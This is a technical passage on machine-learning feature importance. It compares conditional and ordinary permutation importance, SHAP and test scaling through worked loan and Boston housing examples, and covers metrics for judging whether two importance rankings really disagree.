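where g is the model and x′ⱼ is a new value that fits the other features. The factor of ½ is there because the squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, twice their variance.

Borgonovo and colleagues prove that conditional permutation importance equals 2τⱼ if the model predicts perfectly and the loss is squared error. The loss starts at zero, so the rise in loss is the squared change in the output. Ordinary shuffling gives twice a similar index, in which x′ⱼ is drawn independently of the other features.

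The same result holds for a classifier's squared loss if its probabilities are exactly right for every kind of row, even though it can't predict every outcome perfectly. The randomness of the outcomes adds the same amount to the loss before and after the shuffle, so output-based and loss-based importance agree. A gap between them therefore reflects errors in the model's probabilities.

The shuffle itself works on normal scores, which express each value's percentile as a position on the standard bell curve. For income, the steps are:

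1. Convert every feature to normal scores. The median becomes 0 and the 10th percentile becomes −1.28.
2. Use a flexible regression to predict each applicant's income score from the scores of their other features.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual score to get a residual, the part of income that the other features don't explain.
4. Shuffle the residuals among the applicants.
5. Add each applicant's new residual to their own prediction.
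6. Convert the result back to an income at the corresponding percentile.

Suppose an applicant's income is at the 10th percentile and the regression predicts a score of −1.00, leaving a residual of −0.28. If the shuffle replaces that residual with +0.40, the new score is −0.60, which corresponds to about the 27th percentile. The applicant still has a fairly low income, as their other features suggest. An ordinary shuffle could have given them any income in the data.

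Fisher, Rudin and Dominici had already proposed shuffling residuals, but without converting to normal scores. Their version can create impossible values, such as a negative debt. It also assumes that the residuals don't depend on the other features. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) notes that this assumption is restrictive in general but holds if the features are independent or jointly normal.

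Borgonovo and colleagues prove that their shuffled rows follow the original distribution if the features are jointly normal after the conversion. This covers many smooth, one-directional relationships, but not all dependence. Suppose two features are the coordinates of points on a circle. For any horizontal position, the vertical position is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the regression always predicts zero and the residual is the whole score. The method then reduces to an ordinary shuffle and moves points off the circle.

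Another method is to sort rows into groups with similar values of the correlated features and shuffle within each group. With many features, however, the groups must be broad to contain enough rows, so shuffling can again produce unrealistic combinations. According to Burk and colleagues, methods that assume normality are fast but work only for continuous features, while those based on adversarial random forests also work for categorical features but take longer.

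### The cost of restricting the shuffle

Conditional shuffling measures only the information a feature adds to the other features. If a dataset records income in both dollars and euros, each column determines the other. Shuffling one column conditional on the other leaves its values unchanged, so both score zero, however much the model depends on income.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree with any correlated features, even when the model doesn't extrapolate. In the 100-person loan example, low income usually came with high debt, but the training data included all four combinations of income and debt. The table gives the average squared change in the predicted probability.

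| Feature | Ordinary shuffle | Conditional shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.065 | 0.042 |
| Debt | 0.040 | 0.026 |

Both scores fall by 36% because each feature partly predicts the other. A drop after restricting the shuffle therefore does not by itself show that the original score came from extrapolation.

An example from Burk and colleagues shows both effects. The outcome was 2x₁ + x₃ plus noise. The feature x₂ had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. They trained random forests and measured the rise in squared error. For the conditional scores, they used knockoffs, which are artificial copies that keep the relations among the features but carry no extra information about the outcome.

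| Feature | True coefficient | Ordinary shuffle | Conditional shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 6.67 | 3.06 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.15 | 0.004 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1.82 | 1.87 |

Restricting the shuffle removed nearly all the importance wrongly assigned to x₂, but it also more than halved the score of x₁, whose importance was real. The drop for x₁ is close to the theoretical drop for the true formula, from 8 to 2.88, so most of it comes from the overlap with x₂ rather than from extrapolation.

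This can reverse a ranking. In the ten-feature model, Borgonovo and colleagues calculated that the correct conditional importance of x₁ is 0.167 when x₁ is independent of x₂, but only 0.033 when the correlation parameter is 0.9. The lower value is below x₇'s score of about 0.044, even though x₇'s coefficient is half that of x₁.

Researchers disagree about which problem is worse. Hooker and colleagues prefer conditional shuffling or retraining the model without the feature, two methods that measure much the same thing. Their first choice is to combine them by replacing the feature with conditional values and then training a new model. But retraining explains a different model from the one that rejected the applicant. It can also change the ranking for reasons other than extrapolation. In Hooker and Mentch (2019), *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, temperature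 looked important for predicting bicycle rentals when they shuffled it, but unimportant when they retrained the forest after shuffling. A new forest can probably recover much of that information from features such as the season.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider underestimation just as serious as extrapolation. In a linear model with two standardised features whose correlation is ρ, a feature with coefficient β has a total index of β²(1 − ρ²). If both have a coefficient of 1 and the correlation is 0.95, each scores about 0.10. A third, independent feature with a coefficient of only 0.4 scores 0.16 and ranks first. Their alternative changes a feature in small steps, each starting near real rows, and adds up the effects. This avoids long jumps into regions without data and doesn't shrink the scores of correlated features.

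Their objection is strongest when the data may shift. A feature that adds little today because another feature carries the same information can become essential if the two are no longer correlated, and conditional shuffling on the old data does not reveal this risk.

### Impossible houses in the Boston data

Borgonovo and colleagues also used real data on 506 homes in the Boston area, with 13 features and prices in thousands of dollars. They trained three models to predict the price: a linear regression with interactions (the products of every pair of features), a neural network, and a random forest. The linear regression performed best on the test data, explaining about 92% of the variance in prices.

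Ordinary shuffling ranked ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, as the regression's most important feature. Shuffling it raised the squared error by about 220, while always guessing the average price would give a squared error of about 84. When the researchers restricted the shuffle with their normal-score method, the importance of ZN fell to 0.72 and that of the crime rate fell from about 95 to 0.65. Property tax (TAX) and access to highways (RAD) became the most important features.

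Some of this drop is the ordinary effect of conditioning, but extrapolation must account for much of it. On the shuffled data, the model did far worse than one with no information about the homes, and its predictions included extreme values that largely disappeared under the restricted shuffle. The interactions can cause this because, when a row has an unusual combination of features, the model multiplies them together and applies coefficients that were never tested on such a combination.

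The restricted score also depends on the method. With knockoffs built from normal scores, the importance of ZN was still 54, or 75 times the 0.72 from shuffled residuals. Under Borgonovo and colleagues' theory, the two methods should agree if the features are jointly normal after the conversion, so the gap suggests these data don't fit that assumption well.

SHAP had the same problem. For house 63, worth 8.8 and predicted at 6.0, it gave TAX a value of 448. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so the other features' values had to total about −465. One altered version of house 63 used in the calculation had a predicted price of −1,000, or minus a million dollars. The SHAP values may be arithmetically correct, but they describe the regression's predictions for houses that couldn't exist.

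Restricting the shuffle changed the random forest's scores much less. A forest predicts an average of training prices, so even for an impossible house its prediction stays within the range of those prices. This limits the size of the errors but doesn't prevent them, as the forests in the ten-feature test show. The neural network is harder to judge because Borgonovo and colleagues report little effect from extrapolation overall, but its ordinary score for RAD was about 300% higher than the restricted one. RAD and TAX carry much of the same information, so redundancy rather than extrapolation could explain much of that gap.

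### What carries over to classifiers

Shuffling creates the same unrealistic rows for a classifier as for a model that predicts prices, but the errors look different. A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, so a SHAP value on that scale can't reach 448. Log-odds have no such limit, and a logistic regression with interactions can produce extreme values just as the housing model did.

Because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, they can also hide extrapolation. A predicted price of minus a million dollars is obviously wrong, but a log-odds of −50 becomes a probability very close to zero, which looks like a confident prediction for a safe borrower. An analyst who checks only the probabilities could miss the extrapolation.

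*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) introduces a test for random forests based on the altered rows instead of the predictions. For each shuffled row, the test measures the average distance to the training rows in the same leaves. It then compares this with the distance after shuffling an added column of random numbers, which is unrelated to the other features. If shuffling a real feature produces much larger distances, the forest is relying on training rows that don't resemble the altered row. Distances depend on units, so the features need a common scale.

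They applied the test to a forest that identified which of three grape varieties a wine came from, using 178 wines and 13 chemical measurements. Ordinary importance exceeded conditional importance most for proline, flavonoids, colour intensity and alcohol. These features were among the highest-ranked, and the test also showed the clearest signs of extrapolation for them.

This is direct evidence that the problem occurs in classifiers, but it doesn't show how large the resulting error is. Foote and Krizanc treat conditional importance as the true value, so they count the effect of overlapping information as inflation too. The test also becomes unreliable with many features, because all the distances become similar. For a prostate cancer dataset, Foote and Krizanc first had to reduce 630 genes to seven combined features.

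### SHAP and shuffling use different unrealistic rows

Interventional SHAP and ordinary permutation importance both create unrealistic rows, but mostly different ones. Permutation importance changes only one feature per row, while SHAP often changes several. In a model with M features, the SHAP value of feature i gives a weight of 1/M to the comparison between a real row and the same row with only feature i replaced. For the 13 housing features, that is less than 8%. All the other comparisons use rows in which at least one other feature also comes from the background data.

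If a model extrapolates badly, its errors may differ between the two sets of rows. The housing regression gave the following rankings.

| Measure | Most important features, in order |
|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation importance | ZN, TAX, RAD, crime rate |
| SHAP importance | TAX, RAD, crime rate, ZN |

ZN moves from first to fourth, although the model is the same and neither method restricts the rows it creates. The way each method scores features may add to the difference. Permutation importance used squared errors, so a few absurd predictions can dominate it, while SHAP importance averages absolute SHAP values, which gives those predictions less weight.

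The rankings are more likely to match when the model extrapolates well. In Zhu and Apley's experiments, their step-by-step measure agreed closely with both permutation importance and Shapley-based importance when the models extrapolated reliably, but the measures disagreed when the models extrapolated poorly.

Data shift can make the two methods differ more. If incomes rise sharply after a lender trains its model, shuffling recent applications may give an applicant an income higher than almost any in the training data. SHAP with the old background data instead combines recent incomes with debts from before the change. Each method then tests the model on combinations that the other may never produce.

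## Telling real disagreement from noise

Two importance rankings of the same model rarely match exactly, and some of the mismatch comes from randomness in the methods. Before calling a disagreement real, an analyst has to measure it and check that neither chance nor rerunning the methods would produce one as large.

### One pair of rankings, several verdicts

Suppose a lender's classifier has eight features, and the two methods give these invented importance shares.

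| Feature | SHAP share | SHAP rank | Permutation share | Permutation rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.50 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Missed payments | 0.12 | 2 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Debt | 0.10 | 3 | 0.06 | 5 |
| Loan size | 0.08 | 4 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Savings | 0.07 | 5 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Time in job | 0.06 | 6 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Account age | 0.04 | 7 | 0.02 | 8 |
| Number of cards | 0.03 | 8 | 0.03 | 7 |

Cosine similarity treats each column of shares as a vector and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. For shares a and b it is

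Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

which equals 1 if every feature has the same share in both columns. Here it is 0.98, but the income term alone contributes 0.88. If the lender left income as it is and dealt out the other seven permutation shares at random, the cosine would still average 0.98. It therefore says almost nothing about the other seven features.

Top-k Jaccard overlap is the number of features in both top-k lists divided by the number in at least one of them. It ignores the sizes of the shares. The two top-three lists together contain five different features and have only income in common, so the overlap is 1/5, or 0.20.

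Spearman's rank correlation uses every feature's rank. If dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks and n is the number of features, the correlation is 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)). Here the squared differences add up to 36, so the correlation is 0.57.

Rank-biased overlap also covers the whole list but gives the top more weight. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, proposed it for lists such as the results of two search engines. Let A_ℓ be the fraction of features that the two top-ℓ lists have in common. For two complete rankings of n features,

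RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + … + pⁿ⁻¹Aₙ) + pⁿ

where p is between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the first few ranks. The lender's rankings score 0.75 with p = 0.5 and 0.82 with p = 0.875.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists about what they count as disagreement, then defined six metrics to measure it.

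| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | fraction of the top k features that both lists contain |
| Rank agreement | fraction of the top k that both lists contain at the same rank |
| Sign agreement | fraction of the top k that both lists contain with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | fraction of the top k that both lists contain at the same rank and with the same sign |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over a chosen set of features |
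| Pairwise rank agreement | fraction of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order |

Metrics that compare the signs of feature attributions were designed for explanations of single predictions, where a sign shows whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down. They don't suit a comparison of SHAP importance with permutation importance. SHAP importance averages absolute SHAP values, so it has no sign. A permutation score can be negative, but that means shuffling the feature lowered the loss.

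The next table compares the lender's scores with the average scores for random rankings. For cosine, the random version keeps both sets of shares but assigns them to features at random.

| Metric | Lender's score | Random average |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Top-3 Jaccard overlap | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Feature agreement, top 3 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Rank agreement, top 3 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
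| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.57 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.875 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The methods agree that income matters most but disagree about which features come next. Both scores are correct, but someone who reported only the cosine would conclude that the methods agree almost perfectly, while someone who reported only the top-three overlap would conclude that they agree less than random lists do.

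### Working out chance levels

Importance shares are never negative, so unrelated vectors don't have a cosine of zero. If an analyst assigns two sets of shares to n features at random, the average of Σaᵢbᵢ is 1/n, and the average cosine is

1 / (n × √Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

If there are many features and their importance scores follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, then Σaᵢ² is about 2/n and the expected cosine is about 0.5. The expected cosine would be about 0.75 if the scores were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and 1 if they were all equal. The lender's figure is lower, at 0.40, because income dominates both lists.

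For top-k lists, the overlap expected by chance depends on how k compares with the number of features. Kuncheva's *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* shows that two random lists of k features out of n share k²/n features on average. The housing and wine data in the previous section both had 13 features. A top-ten list leaves out only three, so any two such lists share at least seven features. Their Jaccard overlap can't fall below 7/13, or 0.54, and it averages 0.63 for random lists. With 30 features, random top-ten lists share only 3.3 features on average, and the chance Jaccard is about 0.2. An overlap of 0.6 would be strong agreement with 30 features but slightly worse than chance with 13.

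Kuncheva's index corrects for this. If the lists share r features, it is

(r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

This index is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for random ones. Two top-ten lists drawn from the same 13 features have an index of only 0.13 if they share eight features. The lender's top-three lists have an index of −0.07.

The same problem affects one of the tests by Krishna and colleagues. They compared the top five features on COMPAS, a dataset on defendants' risk of reoffending that has only seven features, so feature agreement couldn't fall below 0.6 and random lists would average 0.71. They also found lower rank agreement on a credit dataset with 20 features, and suggested that the larger number of possible rankings might be one reason. The expected rank agreement between random rankings of n features is 1/n, which falls from 0.14 with seven features to 0.05 with 20. Raw scores from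 datasets with different numbers of features are therefore not comparable.

Analysts can also pick the metric that gives the result they want. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, found at least 15 measures of how stable a set of selected features is, and repeated a warning that researchers may come to favour whichever makes their method look best. An analyst should choose the metric and k before seeing the results.

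The correlation between a single pair of random rankings can be well above or below the chance average. For Spearman's correlation, the standard deviation over random rankings of n features is 1/√(n − 1), or 0.38 with eight features. The lender's 0.57 is therefore only one and a half standard deviations above zero. But two methods that examine the same model should agree more than random rankings do, so a more useful baseline is how closely each method's results match when it is run again.

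### How much a SHAP explanation changes when repeated

Hwang and colleagues measured how much explanations of individual predictions change with the random seed. They used two credit datasets, German Credit (988 applicants) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers), a diabetes dataset of 392 patients, and ACS Income, a survey of 45,960 people. They trained five kinds of model on each dataset, from a single decision tree to FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. Keeping each model fixed, they ran Kernel SHAP with five random seeds, each drawing 100 background rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs for every person in the test data. In a separate comparison, they varied the model's training seed instead of the explainer's seed.

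They compared the differences with randomised baselines. For the sizes of the SHAP values, the baseline is the typical distance between two random vectors that divide a fixed total among the features, with most of it going to the same few features. For the rankings, it is the average difference between two noisy copies of one ranking, where copies with more pairs of features in the wrong order are less likely. They varied the settings of both baselines and counted two runs as different if the difference between them exceeded the lowest resulting value. The results for FT-Transformer were as follows.

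| Dataset | Pairs beyond the baseline for size | Pairs beyond the baseline for the top three |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 0% | 30% |
| ACS Income | 0% | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0% | 49% |

An analyst who looked only at distances between SHAP values would have called all these explanations stable. Swapping the ranks of two features barely changes the distance when their values are small. If a borrower's two largest SHAP values are 0.03 and 0.02 and they trade places in the next run, the distance is only 0.014.

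The baselines partly explain the contrast between the two columns. The size baseline assumes that each person's absolute SHAP values sum to 0.4, which gives a threshold of about 0.125 for ten features. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit fell seriously behind on payments, so most predictions are probably low and most SHAP values small. Even a complete reordering might not reach the threshold. The top-three baseline is much easier to exceed because replacing one feature is enough.

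A change in the top three can be trivial if the third and fourth features are nearly tied. This seems to explain many of the changes on the smaller datasets, where the leading feature differed between two runs in only 4% of comparisons on German Credit and 6% on Diabetes. On Give Me Some Credit it differed in 43%, and 68% of borrowers had at least two different leading features over the five runs. Explanations could be unstable even when the prediction was confident. For one German Credit applicant with a 94% predicted chance of being a bad risk, no feature reached the top three in more than three of the five runs. The median applicant in that dataset had three features that reached the top three in at least four runs.

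Using more background rows reduces changes in the top three features. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the number of rows from 100 to 1,600 cut these changes from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all the training rows almost eliminated them.

Retraining the model generally changed explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on the two small datasets, while the reverse was true on the two large ones. For a lender with one deployed model, only the changes from rerunning SHAP count as noise. A retrained model may use the features differently, so a change in its explanation can be accurate.

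### Rankings across a whole dataset

SHAP importance averages over many rows, which cancels some of the noise in individual explanations. *φ-Table* (2025) compared rankings based on 50, 100 or 300 explained rows with a ranking based on up to 600, and found them stable even for small samples. But if every explanation uses the same 100 background rows, averaging can't cancel the error from an unusual background sample, and explaining more rows doesn't help.

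The top of a ranking is often more stable than the middle. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) ranked the features of 100 credit card default models. One feature came first in 96 models and second in the other four, but features in the middle changed position from model to model. The paper concludes that the rankings are consistent because they agree far more than random rankings would. A few features with fixed positions at the top and bottom can be enough to pass that test.

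When many features are unimportant, the bottom of the ranking is the least stable part. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, predicted whether medical shipments would travel by air or by land and sea. They trained each type of model on 20 random splits of the data and compared the SHAP rankings for all 190 pairs of splits.

Logistic regression was the most stable model over all 47 features, with a Spearman's correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the two tree ensembles. The tree ensembles were the most stable for the top five features, with Jaccard overlaps of 0.76 and 0.80, while one of the neural networks scored only 0.38. The ensembles had lower correlations over all features because they gave many features almost no importance, and tiny fluctuations reordered those features. The overlap expected by chance for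 five features out of 47 is about 0.06, so 0.38 is still well above chance.

These comparisons changed the training data, the model and the explained rows together, so they overstate the noise for a fixed model. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), 37% of feature pairs had an unstable order when each of 50 models had its own split into training and test data, compared with 23% when all 50 used the same split and differed only in their training seeds. The paper attributes the difference to the changing test sets, but the training sets changed too.

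An analyst who cares about particular ranks can test them directly. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) treats each score as an average with a standard error, so its procedure applies to both SHAP and permutation importance. The procedure tests whether the first feature is significantly more important than all those below it, then does the same for the second, and so on until a test fails. With two features and equal standard errors, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors to pass at the 5% level. If each standard error is 0.01, shares of 0.12 and 0.10 are too close to rank. The test assumes that the scores are independent, which is only approximately true when they are all computed from the same rows.

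### Comparing each method with itself first

Patel's experiment with banded ages shows why repeat runs matter. It tested SHAP and LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to randomly altered copies of the row. Both methods' scores for age changed under all six ways of banding. The typical change in SHAP was 2.4 to 59 times as large as the change from rerunning it on the original ages. The change in LIME was larger than its own rerun change in only two of the six cases. Without the repeat runs, all six LIME changes would have looked like effects of banding.

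The same check works for a comparison between SHAP and permutation importance:

1. Fix the model, the output scale, the population that supplies the background rows, and the metric. If the metric uses top-k lists, keep k well below the number of features.
2. Run SHAP ten times with new background rows each time, and permutation importance ten times with new shuffles.
3. Within each method, calculate the distance between every pair of runs. Ten runs give 45 distances.
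4. Calculate the 100 distances between a SHAP run and a permutation run.
5. Call the methods discordant only if the median distance between them exceeds the 95th percentile of the distances within each method.

In the lender example, suppose we measure distance as one minus Spearman's correlation, and the typical distance between SHAP and permutation importance is 0.43, as in the table of shares. If 95% of the distances between SHAP runs are below 0.10 and 95% of those between permutation runs are below 0.20, the disagreement between the methods is real. But if permutation runs differ from one another by up to 0.50, a distance of 0.43 between the methods is not evidence of real disagreement.

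To draw conclusions about applicants in general, the analyst should also resample the evaluated rows with replacement before every run. Resampling is essential for test scaling and for exact SHAP with a fixed background, because their results don't vary between runs on the same rows. Without it, any difference, however small, would count as real.

The distances within and between methods must include the same sources of randomness. Patel compared the original and banded ages using the same random seed, but measured the noise using different seeds. In that design, a change smaller than the noise may still be real. In the procedure above, every run should have its own seed and its own sample of rows.

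The 95th-percentile cutoff is a convention, and it can miss a small but consistent difference, such as two features that the methods always rank in opposite order. Averaging each method's runs makes such differences easier to see, but the analyst then has to measure the noise in the averages, for example by comparing the average of five runs with the average of the other five.

Passing the test doesn't show that either method is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that "which of two explanations is correct?" is usually the wrong question, because the methods make different assumptions about what importance means.

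To find out whether a data shift has widened the gap between SHAP and perturbation-based importance, the analyst measures the gap on equally large samples of old and new rows, then repeats the comparison with pairs of random samples from the old rows alone. The shift has widened the gap only if the increase from old to new rows is larger than the differences between pairs of old samples.

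## Why the two measures differ, worked through on one small model

If the gap between SHAP and permutation importance is larger than the noise in either, it comes from what the two measures calculate. Most of the causes show up in a model with only two features:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂

In the training data, the features are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For a lender, f could be a risk score, x₁ an applicant's debt and x₂ the size of the loan, both standardised. The label y is the number the model tries to predict, and the loss is squared error. SHAP means interventional SHAP with training rows as background data, unless otherwise stated.

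### Absolute values and squares

We start with a perfect model, so y = f. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is β(x − μ). Both background averages are zero, so the SHAP values here are 3x₁ and x₂. The average absolute value of a standard normal feature is about 0.80, so the SHAP importances are 2.39 and 0.80, or 75% and 25% of the total.

For permutation importance, take a feature x with coefficient β, and let r be the label minus the other features' terms. The model's error is then r − βx. Shuffling replaces x with x′, a value from another row that has the same distribution but no relation to r. If we expand the squared errors before and after the shuffle, everything cancels on average except the products of r with x and x′. This leaves

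permutation importance of x = 2β × Cov(r, x)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Fisher and colleagues prove an equivalent formula. Adding random noise to the label doesn't change the result, provided the noise is unrelated to the features.

When y = f, r is βx, so permutation importance is 2β² times the variance of x. That gives 18 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, or shares of 90% and 10%. The two measures describe the same model on different scales, because SHAP importance grows in proportion to the coefficient, while permutation importance grows with its square.

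The difference in scale matters more with more features. If one feature has a coefficient of 3 and nine others have a coefficient of 1, the first has a SHAP share of 25% and a permutation share of 50%. Someone comparing those figures might think the methods disagree about how dominant the feature is. Averaging the squared SHAP values instead of the absolute ones removes the gap, because in this setting permutation importance is exactly twice the average squared SHAP value. Measuring permutation importance with absolute error also removes the gap, giving the first feature 25% and the other nine a combined 75%.

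Squaring can also change how the features rank if their distributions have different shapes. Suppose the score adds 12 for a past bankruptcy, which 1% of applicants have. Bankruptcy's SHAP importance is 0.24, well below the 0.80 of x₂, because the feature barely affects the other 99%. Its permutation importance is 2.85, above the 2 of x₂, because squaring gives more weight to a few large effects.

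Statisticians disagree about which scale is right. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) discusses a set of axioms by Verdinelli and Wasserman, one of which requires a feature's importance in a linear model to equal β². Permutation importance satisfies this axiom here, apart from a factor of 2, but SHAP importance doesn't. The axiom is a preference, though, and a lender who wants importance in the units of the score has good reason to prefer |β|.

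Importance shares also depend on whether the analyst reports a difference or a ratio of losses. When y = f, the original loss is zero, so the ratio is undefined. If the label contains noise, the ratios are 19 and 3 at a noise variance of 1, and 5.5 and 1.5 at a variance of 4. The differences remain 18 and 2, so they are the better basis for shares.

### A feature that moves predictions without improving them

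Now suppose the true label is y = 3x₁, so the model's use of x₂ is spurious. SHAP doesn't use labels, so x₂ still gets 25%. For permutation importance, the r of x₂ is y − 3x₁, which is zero for every row, so x₂ gets 0% and x₁ gets 100%.

Both results are useful. An applicant with x₂ = 2 gets a score 2 points higher because of it, so an explanation of the score that left this out would be wrong. But x₂ contributes nothing to the model's accuracy, and some works, including *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018), use "importance" only for a feature's contribution to accuracy.

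A feature with a permutation importance of zero can still make the model's predictions worse. Here the model's squared error averages 1, all of it due to x₂. Shuffling x₂ replaces one useless value with another, so the error stays at 1. Fixing x₂ at its average of 0 for every applicant would cut the error to zero. An analyst who finds a feature with a large SHAP importance and no permutation importance should check whether the model does better with that feature fixed at its average.

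### When the features shift

If y = f again, but new applicants ask for larger loans so that x₂ rises by 3 for everyone, this is pure covariate shift because the relation between features and label is unchanged. With the training background, the SHAP value of x₂ is still x₂ minus its training mean of 0, but x₂ now averages 3. The SHAP importance of x₂ therefore rises from 0.80 to 3.00, while that of x₁ stays at 2.39. x₂ now ranks first, with 56% of the total importance to 44% for x₁.

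Permutation importance doesn't change. Shuffling swaps values among the new applicants, whose loans differ from one another exactly as much as before, so the shares are still 90% and 10%. If the analyst recomputes SHAP with the new applicants as the background, the SHAP value of x₂ becomes x₂ − 3 and the shares return to 75% and 25%.

With the old background, SHAP shows that new applicants score higher than the training population mainly because their loans are larger. With the new background, it shows that differences in debt are the main reason one new applicant scores higher than another. Averaging the SHAP values without taking absolute values separates the two effects. The average for x₂ is zero on the training rows and +3 on the new rows, where +3 is the part of each SHAP value for x₂ that all the new applicants share.

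Only a large shift reverses this ranking. If x₂ rises by 1, the SHAP shares are 67% for x₁ and 33% for x₂, and x₂ overtakes x₁ only after a rise of about 2.4 standard deviations. If the coefficients were similar, a much smaller shift would reverse the ranking.

Shifts can also cancel out in the predictions. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the model x₁ + x₂, in which the two features exchange distributions. The distribution of predictions stays the same, but the distribution of SHAP values changes because one feature now pushes scores up and the other pushes them down. A shift in a feature that the model ignores affects neither SHAP nor permutation importance.

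Unlike a change in average, a change in spread affects both measures. If the standard deviation of x₂ triples while its average stays at 0, x₂'s effect on the score varies as much as x₁'s. Each feature then has a 50% share under both measures, so this shift closes the gap between them.

### When the relation to the label shifts

Concept shift occurs if the applicants stay the same as in the original data but the label changes to y = 3x₁ − x₂. Large loans used to go with higher risk and now go with lower risk, perhaps because the lender has started to offer them only to its safest customers. SHAP importance stays at 75% and 25%, whichever background the analyst uses, because neither the model nor the applicants have changed.

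For x₂, r is now −x₂, so its permutation importance is 2 × 1 × (−1) = −2. The direct calculation gives the same result. Before shuffling, the model's error is −2x₂, with an average square of 4. After shuffling, the error is −x₂ − x₂′, with an average square of 2. Shuffling halves the loss because a random loan size produces smaller squared errors, on average, than the true one.

Fisher and colleagues describe this case, in which a model can score below "no reliance" if it treats a feature as positively related to the label when the relation is negative. They add that there is usually a better model that doesn't rely on the feature. Here, dropping x₂ would reduce the loss to 1.

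Negative scores make importance shares misleading. The scores of 18 and −2 add up to 16, which gives x₁ a share of 112.5%. Setting negative scores to zero gives 100% and 0%, the same shares as if x₂ were merely useless. Taking absolute values gives 90% and 10%, the same as before the shift, which hides the problem. Analysts should report the raw scores whenever one is clearly below zero.

More generally, if the label is 3x₁ + bx₂, the permutation importance of x₂ is 2b. This score measures how well the model's use of x₂ fits the current data, and it can rise as well as fall. If b rose to 10, x₂ would score 20 and outrank x₁, even though the model's coefficient for x₂ would still be 1 and its predictions would be badly wrong.

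### Test scaling responds to both kinds of shift

If test scaling multiplies a feature x by c, the linear model's squared loss rises by

(c − 1)²β² × average of x² − 2(c − 1)β × average of (y − f)x

The first term depends on how far the feature's values are from zero, so it changes when the features shift, while the second depends on the model's errors, so it changes when the label changes. The table gives the shares of x₁ and x₂ in each case, with c = 1.5 for test scaling.

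| Case | SHAP, training background | SHAP, new background | Permutation importance | Test scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = f | 75 / 25 | 75 / 25 | 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 |
| y = 3x₁ | 75 / 25 | 75 / 25 | 100 / 0 | 64 / 36 |
| x₂ rises by 3, y = f | 44 / 56 | 75 / 25 | 90 / 10 | 47 / 53 |
| Spread of x₂ triples, y = f | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| y = 3x₁ − x₂ | 75 / 25 | 75 / 25 | scores of 18 and −2 | 50 / 50 |

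After the rise in x₂, test scaling resembles SHAP with the old background more than permutation importance. This is partly a coincidence, because scaling measures distance from zero, SHAP measures distance from the background average, and the background average in this model is zero.

The last row also depends on whether the feature is scaled up or down. Multiplying x₂ by 1.5 increases the harm it does, so the loss rises by 2.25 and x₂ looks as important as x₁. Multiplying it by 0.5 lowers the loss by 1.75. An analyst who tries only constants above 1 can't tell a useful feature from a harmful one.

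### Explaining predictions and explaining performance

SHAP uses the Shapley formula to explain a model's predictions, while permutation importance changes one feature at a time to explain its loss. We can find out which of these two differences matters by applying the Shapley formula to the loss. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) does this with SAGE, a measure that defines a feature's importance as the predictive power it contributes.

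*Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (Hué, Hurlin and colleagues, 2023) introduces XPER (eXplainable PERformance), a similar method for credit scoring. XPER takes a performance metric, subtracts the value that metric would have if the outcomes were unrelated to the features, and divides the difference among the features with the Shapley formula. SHAP is the special case in which the "metric" is the prediction itself.

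For a linear model with uncorrelated features and squared loss, the XPER value of a feature is 2β × Cov(y, x). This equals its permutation importance, so XPER also gives 90% and 10% when y = f, zero for the spurious feature, and −2 after the concept shift. In the small model, applying the Shapley formula to the loss instead of the prediction is enough to turn the SHAP results into the permutation results, so the formula is not the source of the disagreement.

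The same contrast holds for individual applicants. For a model with one feature and predictions that average zero, Hué and colleagues show that

XPER value = 2 × error × SHAP value + (SHAP value)² + variance of the predictions

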